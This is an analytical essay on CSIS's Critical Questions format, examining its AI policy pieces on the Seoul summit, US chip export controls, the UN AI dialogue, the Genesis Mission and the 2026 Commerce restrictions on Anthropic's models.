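# CSIS Critical Questions on AI policy

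## What a Critical Questions piece is and how one is built

Critical Questions is a publication format of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. Each piece explains a recent event, such as a summit or a new regulation, through a handful of numbered questions and answers (Q1, A1 and so on). CSIS scholars have written in this form since at least 2007, mostly on foreign and security policy, and more recently also on artificial intelligence.

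Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became an independent non-profit in 1987. CSIS calls itself bipartisan and employs more than 275 full-time staff. General Joseph F. Dunford became its chief executive in 2026, succeeding John J. Hamre, who had run it since 2000. CSIS says Congress, the executive branch and the media regularly ask its scholars "to explain the day's events", which fairly describes the purpose of a Critical Questions piece.

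Much of the AI material concerns US government actions such as executive orders and export controls. An executive order is a signed directive in which the president tells federal agencies how to use powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, including the October 2023 rules on advanced chips.

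### The series and its siblings

CSIS's published history gives no start date for the series. The earliest known piece, on Turkish airstrikes in northern Iraq, is dated December 19, 2007. The CSIS home page from November 22, 2006 does not mention the format (CSIS, 2006), but a home page shows only a selection of new work, so the series may be somewhat older.

By the spring of 2008, Critical Questions had its own box on the CSIS home page, with the line "Go to the heart of the matter on today's top issues" (CSIS 2008). On May 10, the page listed three new pieces from different parts of the institution. Sarah E. Mendelson of the Russia and Eurasia Program wrote about Victory Day in Moscow, Peter DeShazo of the Americas Program wrote about a visit by Panama's president, and Sidney Weintraub, who held a chair in political economy, wrote about immigration protests in the United States.

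No programme has had exclusive use of the format since, and its subjects have stayed just as mixed. CSIS's *Analysis* listing for January 2013 includes a piece by Gregory B. Poling on Manila's legal case over its South China Sea claims. Kari A. Bingen wrote one on India's Moon landing in August 2023, and Cancian and Park wrote *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*. CSIS prints a standard notice under the pieces that it takes no specific policy positions and that the views are the authors' own, so any verdict is that of the one or two people who signed the piece.

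CSIS publishes several other formats on the same subjects about as quickly, and a reader can easily mistake one for another. In October 2025, CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed ten recent items: three Critical Questions, three podcast episodes, two Commentaries, a Report and a Blog Post. Readers can't reliably tell the format from the subject. Only one of the three Critical Questions, on the UN's dialogue about AI governance, had AI in its title; the others dealt with a possible peace plan for Ukraine and the meaning of lethality in war. A question in the title doesn't reliably identify the format either, since "Is China Done with Nvidia's AI Chips?" was a podcast episode.

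The differences are in how the authors organize their material and what they want from the reader. A Commentary is a short essay in continuous prose that argues for a thesis, often stated in its title. For example, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* (Mehta and Williams, 2026) argues in its title that people who want AI to advance quickly still have the upper hand in the White House. The title of the Seoul piece discussed below is just the name of the event.

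An Experts React gathers short signed responses from several scholars to one event. CSIS's *Experts React* (2025) on the Trump administration's AI plan followed three executive orders signed on July 23, 2025, and the editors added more responses on July 29. Colleagues can emphasise different things, or disagree, under their own names. A Critical Questions piece presents a single view, usually from one or two authors, though five scholars shared the byline of a defence forecast in January 2013. CSIS does not keep the labels strictly apart, and it calls the collection by Girishankar, Gupta and colleagues "a new Commentary" on the collection's audio page.

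Reports are much longer than Critical Questions pieces. In 2008 CSIS was selling a report by Charles W. Freeman III and Xiaoqing Lu, on environmental health in China, as a 70-page paperback. The Seoul piece is a web page of just over a thousand words. Podcasts are mostly conversations, such as the one in which Gregory C. Allen and Sadie McCullough discussed California's AI safety law, SB 53.

One CSIS podcast series, *Audio Briefs*, overlaps with the written formats. Each episode is either a short spoken summary by the author of a new report or a full reading of a shorter publication. A synthetic voice from the text-to-speech company Eleven Labs reads both the Iran piece and the Seoul piece. The blurbs can also help people sort CSIS's output by format. For example, the blurb for *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Allen and Adamson, introduces it as "a new Critical Questions".

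### Five questions about Seoul

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* is a good example of the format applied to AI. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the summit on May 21 and 22, 2024, the second in a series of international AI meetings that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The piece appeared the day after the summit closed. Allen, who wrote it with Georgia Adamson, directed the Wadhwani AI Center, the CSIS programme on AI governance, geopolitics and national security, where Adamson was a research associate. Cancian and Park are also a senior scholar and a research associate.

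An unnumbered paragraph before the questions gives the dates, the hosts, and the mixture of virtual and in-person sessions. It also gives the overall conclusion, without the reasons for it. Allen and Adamson write that the event "succeeded in its goal to continue momentum" after the British summit.

Q1 asks what happened at the first summit, and A1 is plain background. Officials, technology executives, researchers and civil society groups met to discuss the safety and regulation of frontier models, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day. They agreed to meet again every six months, in South Korea in May 2024 and then in France "sometime in 2025". (The gap between Seoul and Paris turned out to be nearly nine months.)

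Q2 is about the major outcomes of that first summit, so two of the five questions concern an event six months old. The answer is useful to a newcomer because it covers the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, the decisions of the United States and the United Kingdom to create AI safety institutes (government bodies with the expertise to test advanced models), and an expert panel whose interim scientific report came out as the Seoul meeting began. But the answer is less neutral than the question. According to A2, AI safety was "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern" after the declaration. This predicts that the concern will last, but it is worded as historical fact, and few readers will stop to question it among the dates and signatory counts.

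A3, on the agenda, is the most purely descriptive of the five answers. On the first day, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a virtual leaders' session where selected companies presented their safety measures. On the second day, digital ministers met in Seoul, while the South Korean foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same place. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which the authors mention without comment.

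Q4 asks what the summit achieved. A4 is the longest answer, about a third of the whole, and in it the authors argue openly. They first claim that the summit reinforced international commitment to safe AI and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda, and they quote Yoon in support. They then address the sceptics, who in April had expected a diminished and largely irrelevant sequel. They accept that there "has some merit" in one criticism, that the extra topics diluted what had set the British summit apart from many other AI meetings. They also concede that attendance was down and press coverage "a bit lower", but regard both as normal for a "mini summit".

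In their reply, which follows a "However", Allen and Adamson say there were at least two substantive outcomes but label only the "first", so the reader has to work out where the second begins. The first is the spread of safety institutes to Japan, South Korea and Canada, with the European Commission's AI Office playing a similar role for the EU. The second is presumably the statement of intent, from ten countries and the EU, that these bodies would cooperate as a network. On this reading, Seoul gave international scale to the idea of a safety institute, which Bletchley had established.

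This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Seoul was irrelevant. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of dilution, because both outcomes concern safety and neither came from the new topics. The piece describes the wider agenda as an achievement in one paragraph and as a fair ground for criticism in the next. It also gives no dates for the new institutes, so a reader cannot tell how many of them the summit helped create.

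A more serious gap is that the piece omits the voluntary safety commitments AI companies made at Seoul. A3 mentions the companies only as presenters of measures they had already taken. Nine months later, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a Critical Questions by Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Wadhwani AI Center, reported that many of the firms had complied with those commitments. The declaration from the Paris summit also mentions them. The Seoul piece appeared one day after the event, so it could easily miss what people would later remember about it, and it probably did.

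### The forecast for France

In Q5, on what comes next, Allen and Adamson report that France would host an "AI Action Summit" in early 2025. No official agenda existed yet, but they write that "officials told CSIS that AI safety will be only one of five topics". They don't give the officials' names, ranks or government. A Washington think tank can offer information from private conversations that newspaper readers couldn't get on their own, but readers can't judge how well placed the source was. Caroli uses the same kind of sourcing in the Paris piece, citing unnamed European officials who say they may ask for an end to the summits.

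President Emmanuel Macron had recently spoken of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. The piece takes this as a clue that those five subjects would get more attention in Paris than safety, which it says could shrink to "a subset of the governance conversation".

The summit took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. It had five themes, as the officials had said. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists them as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Only governance was also among Macron's five areas. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, by the law firm Akin Gump, places safety under "Trust in AI" rather than governance, and gives that theme's stated aim as building trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security.

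Macron's list was a better guide to the mood. Caroli describes a summit about adoption and investment, at which France announced more than €109 billion in commitments and Macron promoted French nuclear power as an answer to AI's energy needs. In Caroli's account, safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents and was far from the centre of the leaders' speeches. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity". Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

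Caroli overstates the case on the documents. The declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that commends the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, and it lists safe and secure AI among its priorities. However, it contains no substantial new safety measures. Caroli reports that safety was also a lively subject at the roughly 100 side events, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed the first International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the summit.

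The main forecast, that safety would recede in France, held up. Supporters and critics of the result both saw this. eTrade for all, which judged Paris a success, also described the end of Bletchley's focus on risk. But Allen and Adamson deserve only moderate credit for foresight, because the French government had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name when they wrote. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, written before the Paris meeting, reports that the new name alone had worried some in the AI safety community. The result weakens A2 more than it supports A5. A concern that A2 described as "firmly entrenched" after November 2023 had slipped to the margins of the same summit series fifteen months later, as Allen and Adamson themselves predicted in A5.

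### What the form makes easy and hard

The question format helps newcomers get oriented. Someone who had never heard of Bletchley Park could read A1 and A2 in about two minutes and follow the news from Seoul, while a specialist could go straight to A4. Each answer also mostly stands on its own, which suits a reporter or congressional aide who needs one quotable paragraph. But someone who quotes one answer may miss a qualification in another. The forecast in A5, for example, undercuts the line about entrenchment in A2.

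The authors also write the questions, so they choose what gets asked. Caroli's last question is whether AI safety has "really disappeared" from the Paris summit, and the word "really" suggests that the answer will be no. (The numbering in Caroli's piece skips from Q6 to Q8, perhaps because it was written quickly.) None of the questions in the Seoul piece cover what the companies promised, or why China was invited to only one of the two sessions.

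Answers this short leave little room for sustained argument. A4 has room for an objection, a partial concession and a reply, but not for a rejoinder. Allen and Adamson write that government capacity on AI safety "will soon increase dramatically" because more countries are setting up institutes. Whether that follows depends on the institutes' budgets and staff, and on whether companies would let them test models before release, but none of the five questions examines these points.

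## 2022 to January 2025: explaining the chip export rules

US chip export rules are harder to explain in this format than the Seoul summit, because a company's right to ship a chip can depend on a small numerical difference. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of these rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required licences for certain advanced chips, for computers containing them, and for items bound for supercomputers in China. It also restricted the machinery for making advanced chips and the help Americans could give Chinese factories producing them. BIS justified the controls by citing China's drive to use civilian technology for its military.

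Matthew Reynolds of CSIS's Economics Program explained these rules in the Critical Questions piece *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*. It mentions an October 16 speech, so it appeared at least nine days after the rules. Reynolds focused on strategy and gave no performance thresholds for chips. Reynolds mainly argued that Washington had stopped trying to keep China a few generations behind and now wanted to halt its progress at a fixed point. The piece also said that Beijing could harass foreign firms or cut off critical minerals, but had "little to gain" from escalation. By the following summer, China had banned some products of the American chipmaker Micron and restricted exports of gallium and germanium. Reynolds had named both methods of retaliation but underestimated Beijing's willingness to use them.

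### Why the 2023 update needed explaining

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon found a way around the 2022 rule. The rule combined limits on processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later overview by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, puts the interconnect limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 chips for China with slower interconnects, the A800 at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800 at 300. They were legal to export and still useful for training AI. Allen noted in a 2025 CSIS paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s.

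BIS responded on October 17, 2023, with three rules that covered chips and chipmaking machinery and added 13 Chinese firms to the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. The law firm ArentFox Schiff described the package as "another 400-something pages of export controls" in *NOT Letting The Chips Fall Where They May* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, told reporters the same day that there was "a lot to digest" (CNAS, 2023).

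The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the new chip rule, responded to a complaint that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations anyway. It had given an hour-long public briefing on the day it published the 2022 rules. This time it scheduled one for 20 days after the release, on November 6, according to a notice carried by Visual Compliance (2023), a trade compliance service. The official text did not appear in the Federal Register until October 25. Until then, readers had a pre-publication version, with a warning that the official text would prevail if the two differed. Outside explainers could therefore be very useful for at least a week.

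### Six answers within the week

CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) appeared in that first week. It describes the rules as released "this week", so it came out at most five days after them. Its text does not use the name Critical Questions, but it has the series' numbered questions and answers.

William Reinsch, the senior author, held the Scholl Chair, the CSIS programme on international business and trade. The other authors were Matthew Schleich, an intern, and Thibault Denamiel, a research associate. Reinsch had served as under secretary of commerce for export administration, according to his CSIS biography, *William Alan Reinsch*. A year earlier, in *Export Control*, a CSIS column on the 2022 rules, he had left the detailed description to "the practitioners and other experts" and recommended a summary by Allen.

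The six questions cover what the original rules contained, what loopholes Chinese firms found, how the update complements those rules, how the earlier controls affected US industry, how industry reacted to the prospect of new ones, and what the controls leave out. A short conclusion follows.

The most useful finding, in A6, is that the rules did not stop Chinese firms from renting computing power. A company in China could not buy an A100 without a licence, but it could use one in another country through a cloud service. A2 had already reported that the Chinese AI firm iFlyTek rented access to A100s through third parties. BIS acknowledged concern about cloud access but only asked for public comments, including on "know your customer" rules that would make cloud companies check who their clients were.

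The authors took the request for comments as a sign that another update was coming. Nearly fourteen months later, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo, still described the cloud rules as "proposed", so the gap the authors had identified within days remained open.

The choice of questions favours industry. Two of the six are about US companies, and none is about allied governments, whose cooperation the controls needed. A4 reports that the equipment maker Lam Research warned it could lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue, and A5 quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and two statements by the Semiconductor Industry Association. Neither answer includes a reply from anyone who thought the losses were exaggerated or worth bearing.

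### Checking the thresholds

In A3, Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel explain that the chip controls now rest on two metrics, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. They define neither, although the definitions in the BIS text are short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

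MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip with a datasheet figure of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits therefore has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one rated at 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The applicable die area includes only logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced chips use.

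BIS replaced the interconnect speed test with a performance density test to stop buyers from getting around a limit on large chips by combining many small ones. The rule has an upper tier of the most powerful chips and a lower tier of weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large AI systems. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's two tests.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density in the BIS rule | Performance density in the CSIS piece |
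|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 1.6 to 2.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The third row contains an error. It looks like a typing mistake, since the lower tier has to end where the upper one begins, and the correct figure, 5.92, appears in the other two places. For chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, the fourth row covers any density of 3.2 or more, so the error leaves a gap only for densities between 2.92 and 3.2.

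A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an applicable die area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 3.0. Under the real rule it belongs to the lower tier, but according to the CSIS piece it fits neither tier. If the die were 740 square millimetres, the density would be 3.24 and the fourth row would apply. At 830 square millimetres, the density would be 2.89 and the third row would apply even with the misprint. For a chip of this power, the mistake matters only if the die measures between 750 and about 822 square millimetres. Few readers would ever have such a chip, but any who did would classify it wrongly.

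Two other errors in A3 affect more chips. A3 says that chips outside both tiers could fall into a "gray zone" where exporters must still notify the government. In the rule, notification is a condition of a licence exception for chips inside the tiers. The exception covers data-centre chips in the lower tier, and also chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not designed or marketed for data centres. To send one of these to China, an exporter must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. This error happens to partly offset the misprint, because the owner of the hypothetical chip would wrongly conclude that it was outside the tiers but would still be warned that it might need notification, as it does under the rule.

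The paper also states that chips for "non-military end uses" will mostly not need a licence. But the rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. A Chinese company that wanted H100s for a shopping assistant would still need a licence. The confusion may come from the licence exception, which does exclude military users.

The remaining errors are less serious. A1 describes the 2022 chip category by a transfer rate of "600 gigabytes", leaving out "per second" and the separate limit on processing power. It also calls AMD's MI250 chip the "NI250". A2 repeats half a sentence about the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, with new typing errors the second time. CSIS has changed parts of its web page since publication, which now lists Denamiel as a former fellow, but the wrong density band is still there.

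Most of the piece is nevertheless sound. It correctly describes the three rules, the 13 new listings, the wider set of countries and the closure of the A800 and H800 loophole. BIS also made mistakes, despite having far more time and staff, but unlike CSIS it published corrections. On March 29, 2024, it released a rule to correct and clarify the October package, as the law firm Akin reported in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor*. The agency admitted to "inadvertent errors" in a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

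### The same rules as a Commentary

CSIS probably published an essay on the same package before the question-and-answer piece. Emily Benson, who directed its Project on Trade and Technology, wrote *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), which is described as a commentary in its closing acknowledgement. It came out on October 18, the day after the package's release.

Benson gives no numerical thresholds for chips, and so makes no errors about them. She explains that BIS had replaced interconnect speed with performance density, a change that Reinsch and colleagues omit. She names several of the newly listed Chinese firms, including the chip designer Biren, and explains that the machinery rule was meant to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions but went further than the Dutch on some equipment. She also considers Beijing's likely response and the effect on a planned meeting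 between Presidents Biden and Xi, but mentions cloud computing only in a clause.

Benson makes the same mistake about a "gray zone" outside the thresholds, which suggests that the two CSIS texts had a common source. Benson also writes that most consumer chips would benefit from a "presumption of approval". BIS would apply that presumption to licence applications for countries without an arms embargo, but most consumer chips needed no licence under the new chip category.

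Benson's essay is the better guide for a congressional aide preparing for a hearing, because it explains what the government was trying to do and what might go wrong. It is also more useful to an exporter on timing. Benson explains that the rules take effect after 30 days and stay open for comment for 60, while the question-and-answer piece by Reinsch and colleagues gives no dates for either. That piece does at least show an exporter which numbers to look up.

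But exporters could not safely rely on either text when deciding whether to ship. On October 24, Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the licence requirements to some of its products immediately, more than three weeks before the official date of November 17. CSIS could not have known this. The law firm Simpson Thacher told its clients about it in a November 2 memo, *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023). Another firm, Gibson Dunn, had sent out a detailed alert, *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*, on October 25, the day the official text appeared.

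### A long report and an emergency podcast

For the next two major rules, Allen used other formats. The Biden administration tightened the controls again on December 2, 2024, and Allen responded with a long CSIS report, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. It quotes a speech given on December 7, so it took at least five days, about as long as the Reinsch piece or slightly longer. The extra depth may therefore have added little time, though Allen had been following these rules closely since 2022.

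The report divides the new controls into eight actions and explains each one. The most important was a ban on selling China advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processors. The 2023 piece lacked the kind of explanation Allen gives for this rule's new metric, memory bandwidth density. Allen defines it (gigabytes per second divided by the area of the memory package or stack in square millimetres), gives the threshold of 3.3, and tells readers which products fall on each side. China could still buy HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, under strict conditions, but nothing more advanced. Government officials confirmed to CSIS that this was the intention. Readers can check the threshold against the products, which would make a misprint much easier to spot.

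Allen also questioned whether the controls worked. Anonymous industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese firms had used shell companies to keep buying American equipment. The officials in the Seoul piece were also anonymous, but here the sources support a detailed argument about enforcement.

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited AI chip exports to most of the world. In *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), an "emergency podcast" CSIS published the same day, Allen explains the rule to the host, his CSIS colleague Andrew Schwartz. The United States and 18 partners could buy freely, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy nothing. Every other country could buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, or 100,000 if it signed an agreement with Washington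 to separate its AI sector from China's.

The rule set these caps in units of processing performance. Allen converts them into H100s because that is "more easy to think about", and compares them with Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, which had 100,000. This is less exact than the legal text, but a listener will remember it. The podcast format also allows for disagreement. When Schwartz suggests that the controls cut deeply into Nvidia's business, Allen replies that the company was sold out and had not told investors to expect any lost revenue. A similar exchange would have improved the industry answers in the 2023 piece.

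Allen could explain a complicated rule within hours, with less harm to accuracy than one might expect, because companies had been fighting over drafts for weeks and Allen had been talking to officials and AI executives. The visible errors are mostly in the transcript, where the AI researcher François Chollet appears as "Francoise Sole" and the limit of 100,000 chips appears as a "100,000 dollar cap". Allen's political guess was less accurate. Allen thought that Marco Rubio and Mike Waltz, both about to join the Trump administration, might find the policy attractive, but in May 2025 the administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

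*Where the Chips Fall* also misstates the October 2023 rules, even though Harithas and Schumacher wrote it more than a year after they came out. It says BIS cut the TPP threshold "from 4,800 to 1,600 Giga operations per second". BIS kept the 4,800 threshold, and the lower figure applies only to chips that also have a high enough performance density. The unit is wrong too, because TPP is calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second, not billions, by bit length. The threshold error is more misleading than the mistake in the 2023 piece, because it implies that every chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 is controlled, whatever its performance density.

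## 2025 and 2026: executive orders, AI diplomacy and controls on AI models

Donald Trump returned to the presidency a week after the AI Diffusion Framework came out. Over the next year and a half, CSIS scholars used Critical Questions to explain, among other things, the launch of a United Nations forum, an executive order on science, and a letter from the Commerce Department to one company.

### A forum the United States rejected

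The United Nations launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance on September 25, 2025. The annual meeting covers safe AI development, poorer countries' lack of AI capacity, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. Twelve days later, CSIS published *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande. Its six questions cover where the dialogue came from, what speakers said, how their statements compared with earlier ones, why the Trump administration rejects global AI governance, why China favours it, and what comes next.

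A1 is a short history of how the UN agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. A UN advisory body recommended both in September 2024. The panel would be like the existing ones on climate change and atomic radiation, and the dialogue would draw on its expertise. UN members committed to both that month. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly approved the result by consensus in August 2025.

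According to A2, only the United States objected. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council the day before the launch that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. US officials then stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part. China sided with developing countries and warned against "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

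A3 is the most useful answer because it shows how new the American position was. Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration then supported the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty. Even in February 2025, when the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, its officials had not rejected global governance outright.

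If the General Assembly approved the dialogue by consensus in August, the United States did not block it, yet denounced the whole idea a month later. Caroli and Mande don't explain this, and in A6 they mention speeches "during the vote" on the resolution, which seems inconsistent with approval by consensus.

The two answers about motives use different kinds of evidence. A4 supports its account of the American motive by quoting the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which criticizes "burdensome regulations" and Chinese influence in international bodies. A5 asserts that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to blunt American leadership and gain soft power. The Chinese statements it quotes, on inclusiveness and against "unilateralism and protectionism", are consistent with that motive but don't establish it. A5's claim is therefore an inference, though many China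 specialists would agree with it.

The piece makes no policy recommendations. A6 concludes that Washington's rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance" and leaves room for China to lead. It advises readers to watch whether governments or independent experts would control the scientific panel, and notes that the dialogue excludes military AI. The first full meeting took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a discussion about the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else, the theme Caroli and Mande had picked out. The American position did not soften. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* podcast from October 1, 2026 has "Trump Rejects Global Governance at UNGA" in its title.

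### An executive order on science

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within ten years. CSIS published *The Genesis Mission*, by Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges, on December 4. It is longer and more opinionated than the UN piece. Its questions cover what the mission is, why the administration is launching it now, how AI can speed up discovery, what could go wrong in implementation, how to evaluate the mission, and how it compares with earlier national projects.

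The plan centres on a computing platform run by the Department of Energy. It would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with decades of federal scientific data, so that researchers can train specialised models and automate parts of their work. To show why this might be useful, A3 cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years.

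A2 gives two reasons for the order, which are competition from China and a worldwide slowdown in which research spending rises faster than results. Girishankar and Borges admit that nobody is sure what caused the slowdown. The easy discoveries may be gone, the quality of researchers may have fallen, or the boundaries between disciplines may keep scientists on narrow problems. They move on "regardless of the cause" too quickly, because the cause affects how much AI can help. Faster experiments are a good remedy if the remaining problems are harder, but they do less about the boundaries between disciplines.

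A4, the strongest part, identifies a shortage of AI specialists willing to work for federal pay, scattered data that agencies can't legally or technically share, and a lack of new money. The order relied on reallocating existing resources, so some laboratories and research programmes would lose some of theirs. It also set a 270-day deadline, which fell on August 21, 2026, for a first working version of the platform.

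Girishankar and Borges recommend that the Department of Energy use its existing legal tools creatively. These include cooperative research agreements with companies, flexible contracts known as other transaction authorities, advisory committees, and a departmental foundation that can bring in industry and philanthropic support. In A5, they add five tests for the mission: whether it sets goals at the right level, makes collaboration between sectors viable, protects security without stifling openness, provides for evaluation, and allows changes of course.

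CSIS's Economic Security and Technology Department, which Girishankar heads, had presented these tests to the National Science Board in December 2024, almost a year before the order. Having a framework ready probably helped the authors publish a substantial piece in ten days, and it also explains why the tests seem general. None sets a number or a date, and the authors leave the definition of research output to later discussion, so it is still unclear what the government has promised to double.

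In April 2026, Liu (2026) backed up the warning about money, reporting for Tech Policy Press that significant budget cuts at the agencies leading on AI could undermine the mission's goals.

### A licence requirement for two AI models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to impose export controls on the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An administration official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Tech Policy Press says the jailbroken model was Fable 5 and traces the report to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to the government. Reuters saw a copy of the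 letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. An online service can't easily separate foreigners from Americans in that time, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone. The company pointed out that the jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

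Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require a licence from one company without publishing a rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. This extends the idea of a deemed export, in which US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California has legally exported them to China.

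Applying this to an AI model is harder. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work). Mayer Brown calls the extension of controls to models and to access "unprecedented". Chris McGuire, an export controls analyst, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the Biden administration had already regulated the export of models, though the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. "Unprecedented" therefore fits the control on access better than the control on models. BIS had left open a similar question about cloud access in its 2023 chip rules.

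Koren, Kurland and Mehta discussed the dispute in *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic’s Latest Models* on June 16, four days after the letter. CSIS released a synthetic-voice reading the same day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the letter. Readers therefore could not check the explainer against the official text, as they could with the hundreds of pages of chip rules, and had to depend on leaks, Anthropic's statement and people who knew how the department worked.

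Two of the three authors had worked at BIS. Kate Koren had been acting director of the office that evaluates technology, according to CSIS's *Kate Koren* page. Kevin Kurland spent 28 years at the bureau and held its two most senior career posts, one in an acting capacity, according to CSIS's *Kevin Kurland* page.

Their piece, subtitled "What Comes Next?", appeared ten days before the department allowed a partial release to trusted partners on June 26. On June 30 the department removed all the restrictions, eighteen days after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and criticised its "recurring flip-flopping". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and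 had not needed one.

### Reinsch on the same dispute

William Reinsch, the senior author of the 2023 chip piece, retired from CSIS in March 2026 but kept writing his column. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a CSIS Commentary published on June 24, he recommends the piece by his colleagues Koren et al. to readers who want to know how the controls came about and how the dispute might end. He wanted his own piece to put the case in historical context.

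Reinsch describes a dilemma for governments. Controlling too little lets adversaries gain military capabilities, but controlling too much deprives American companies of the revenue that pays for the next generation of products and leads foreign buyers to look for substitutes or build their own. He says this has happened before with technologies including night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. In his view, China hawks wrongly assume that American technology will always be the best, while their opponents overlook how much of what America exports will end up in China and Russia anyway.

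Reinsch thought Anthropic would most likely add cyber defences and testing until the government was satisfied, but he doubted that any such fix could be permanent. The controls ended six days later. He was right to expect that a quick technical settlement would be under discussion, and Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting Commerce officials since at least June 15. But he did not anticipate the intermediate stage, in which the government chose which organisations could use a model.

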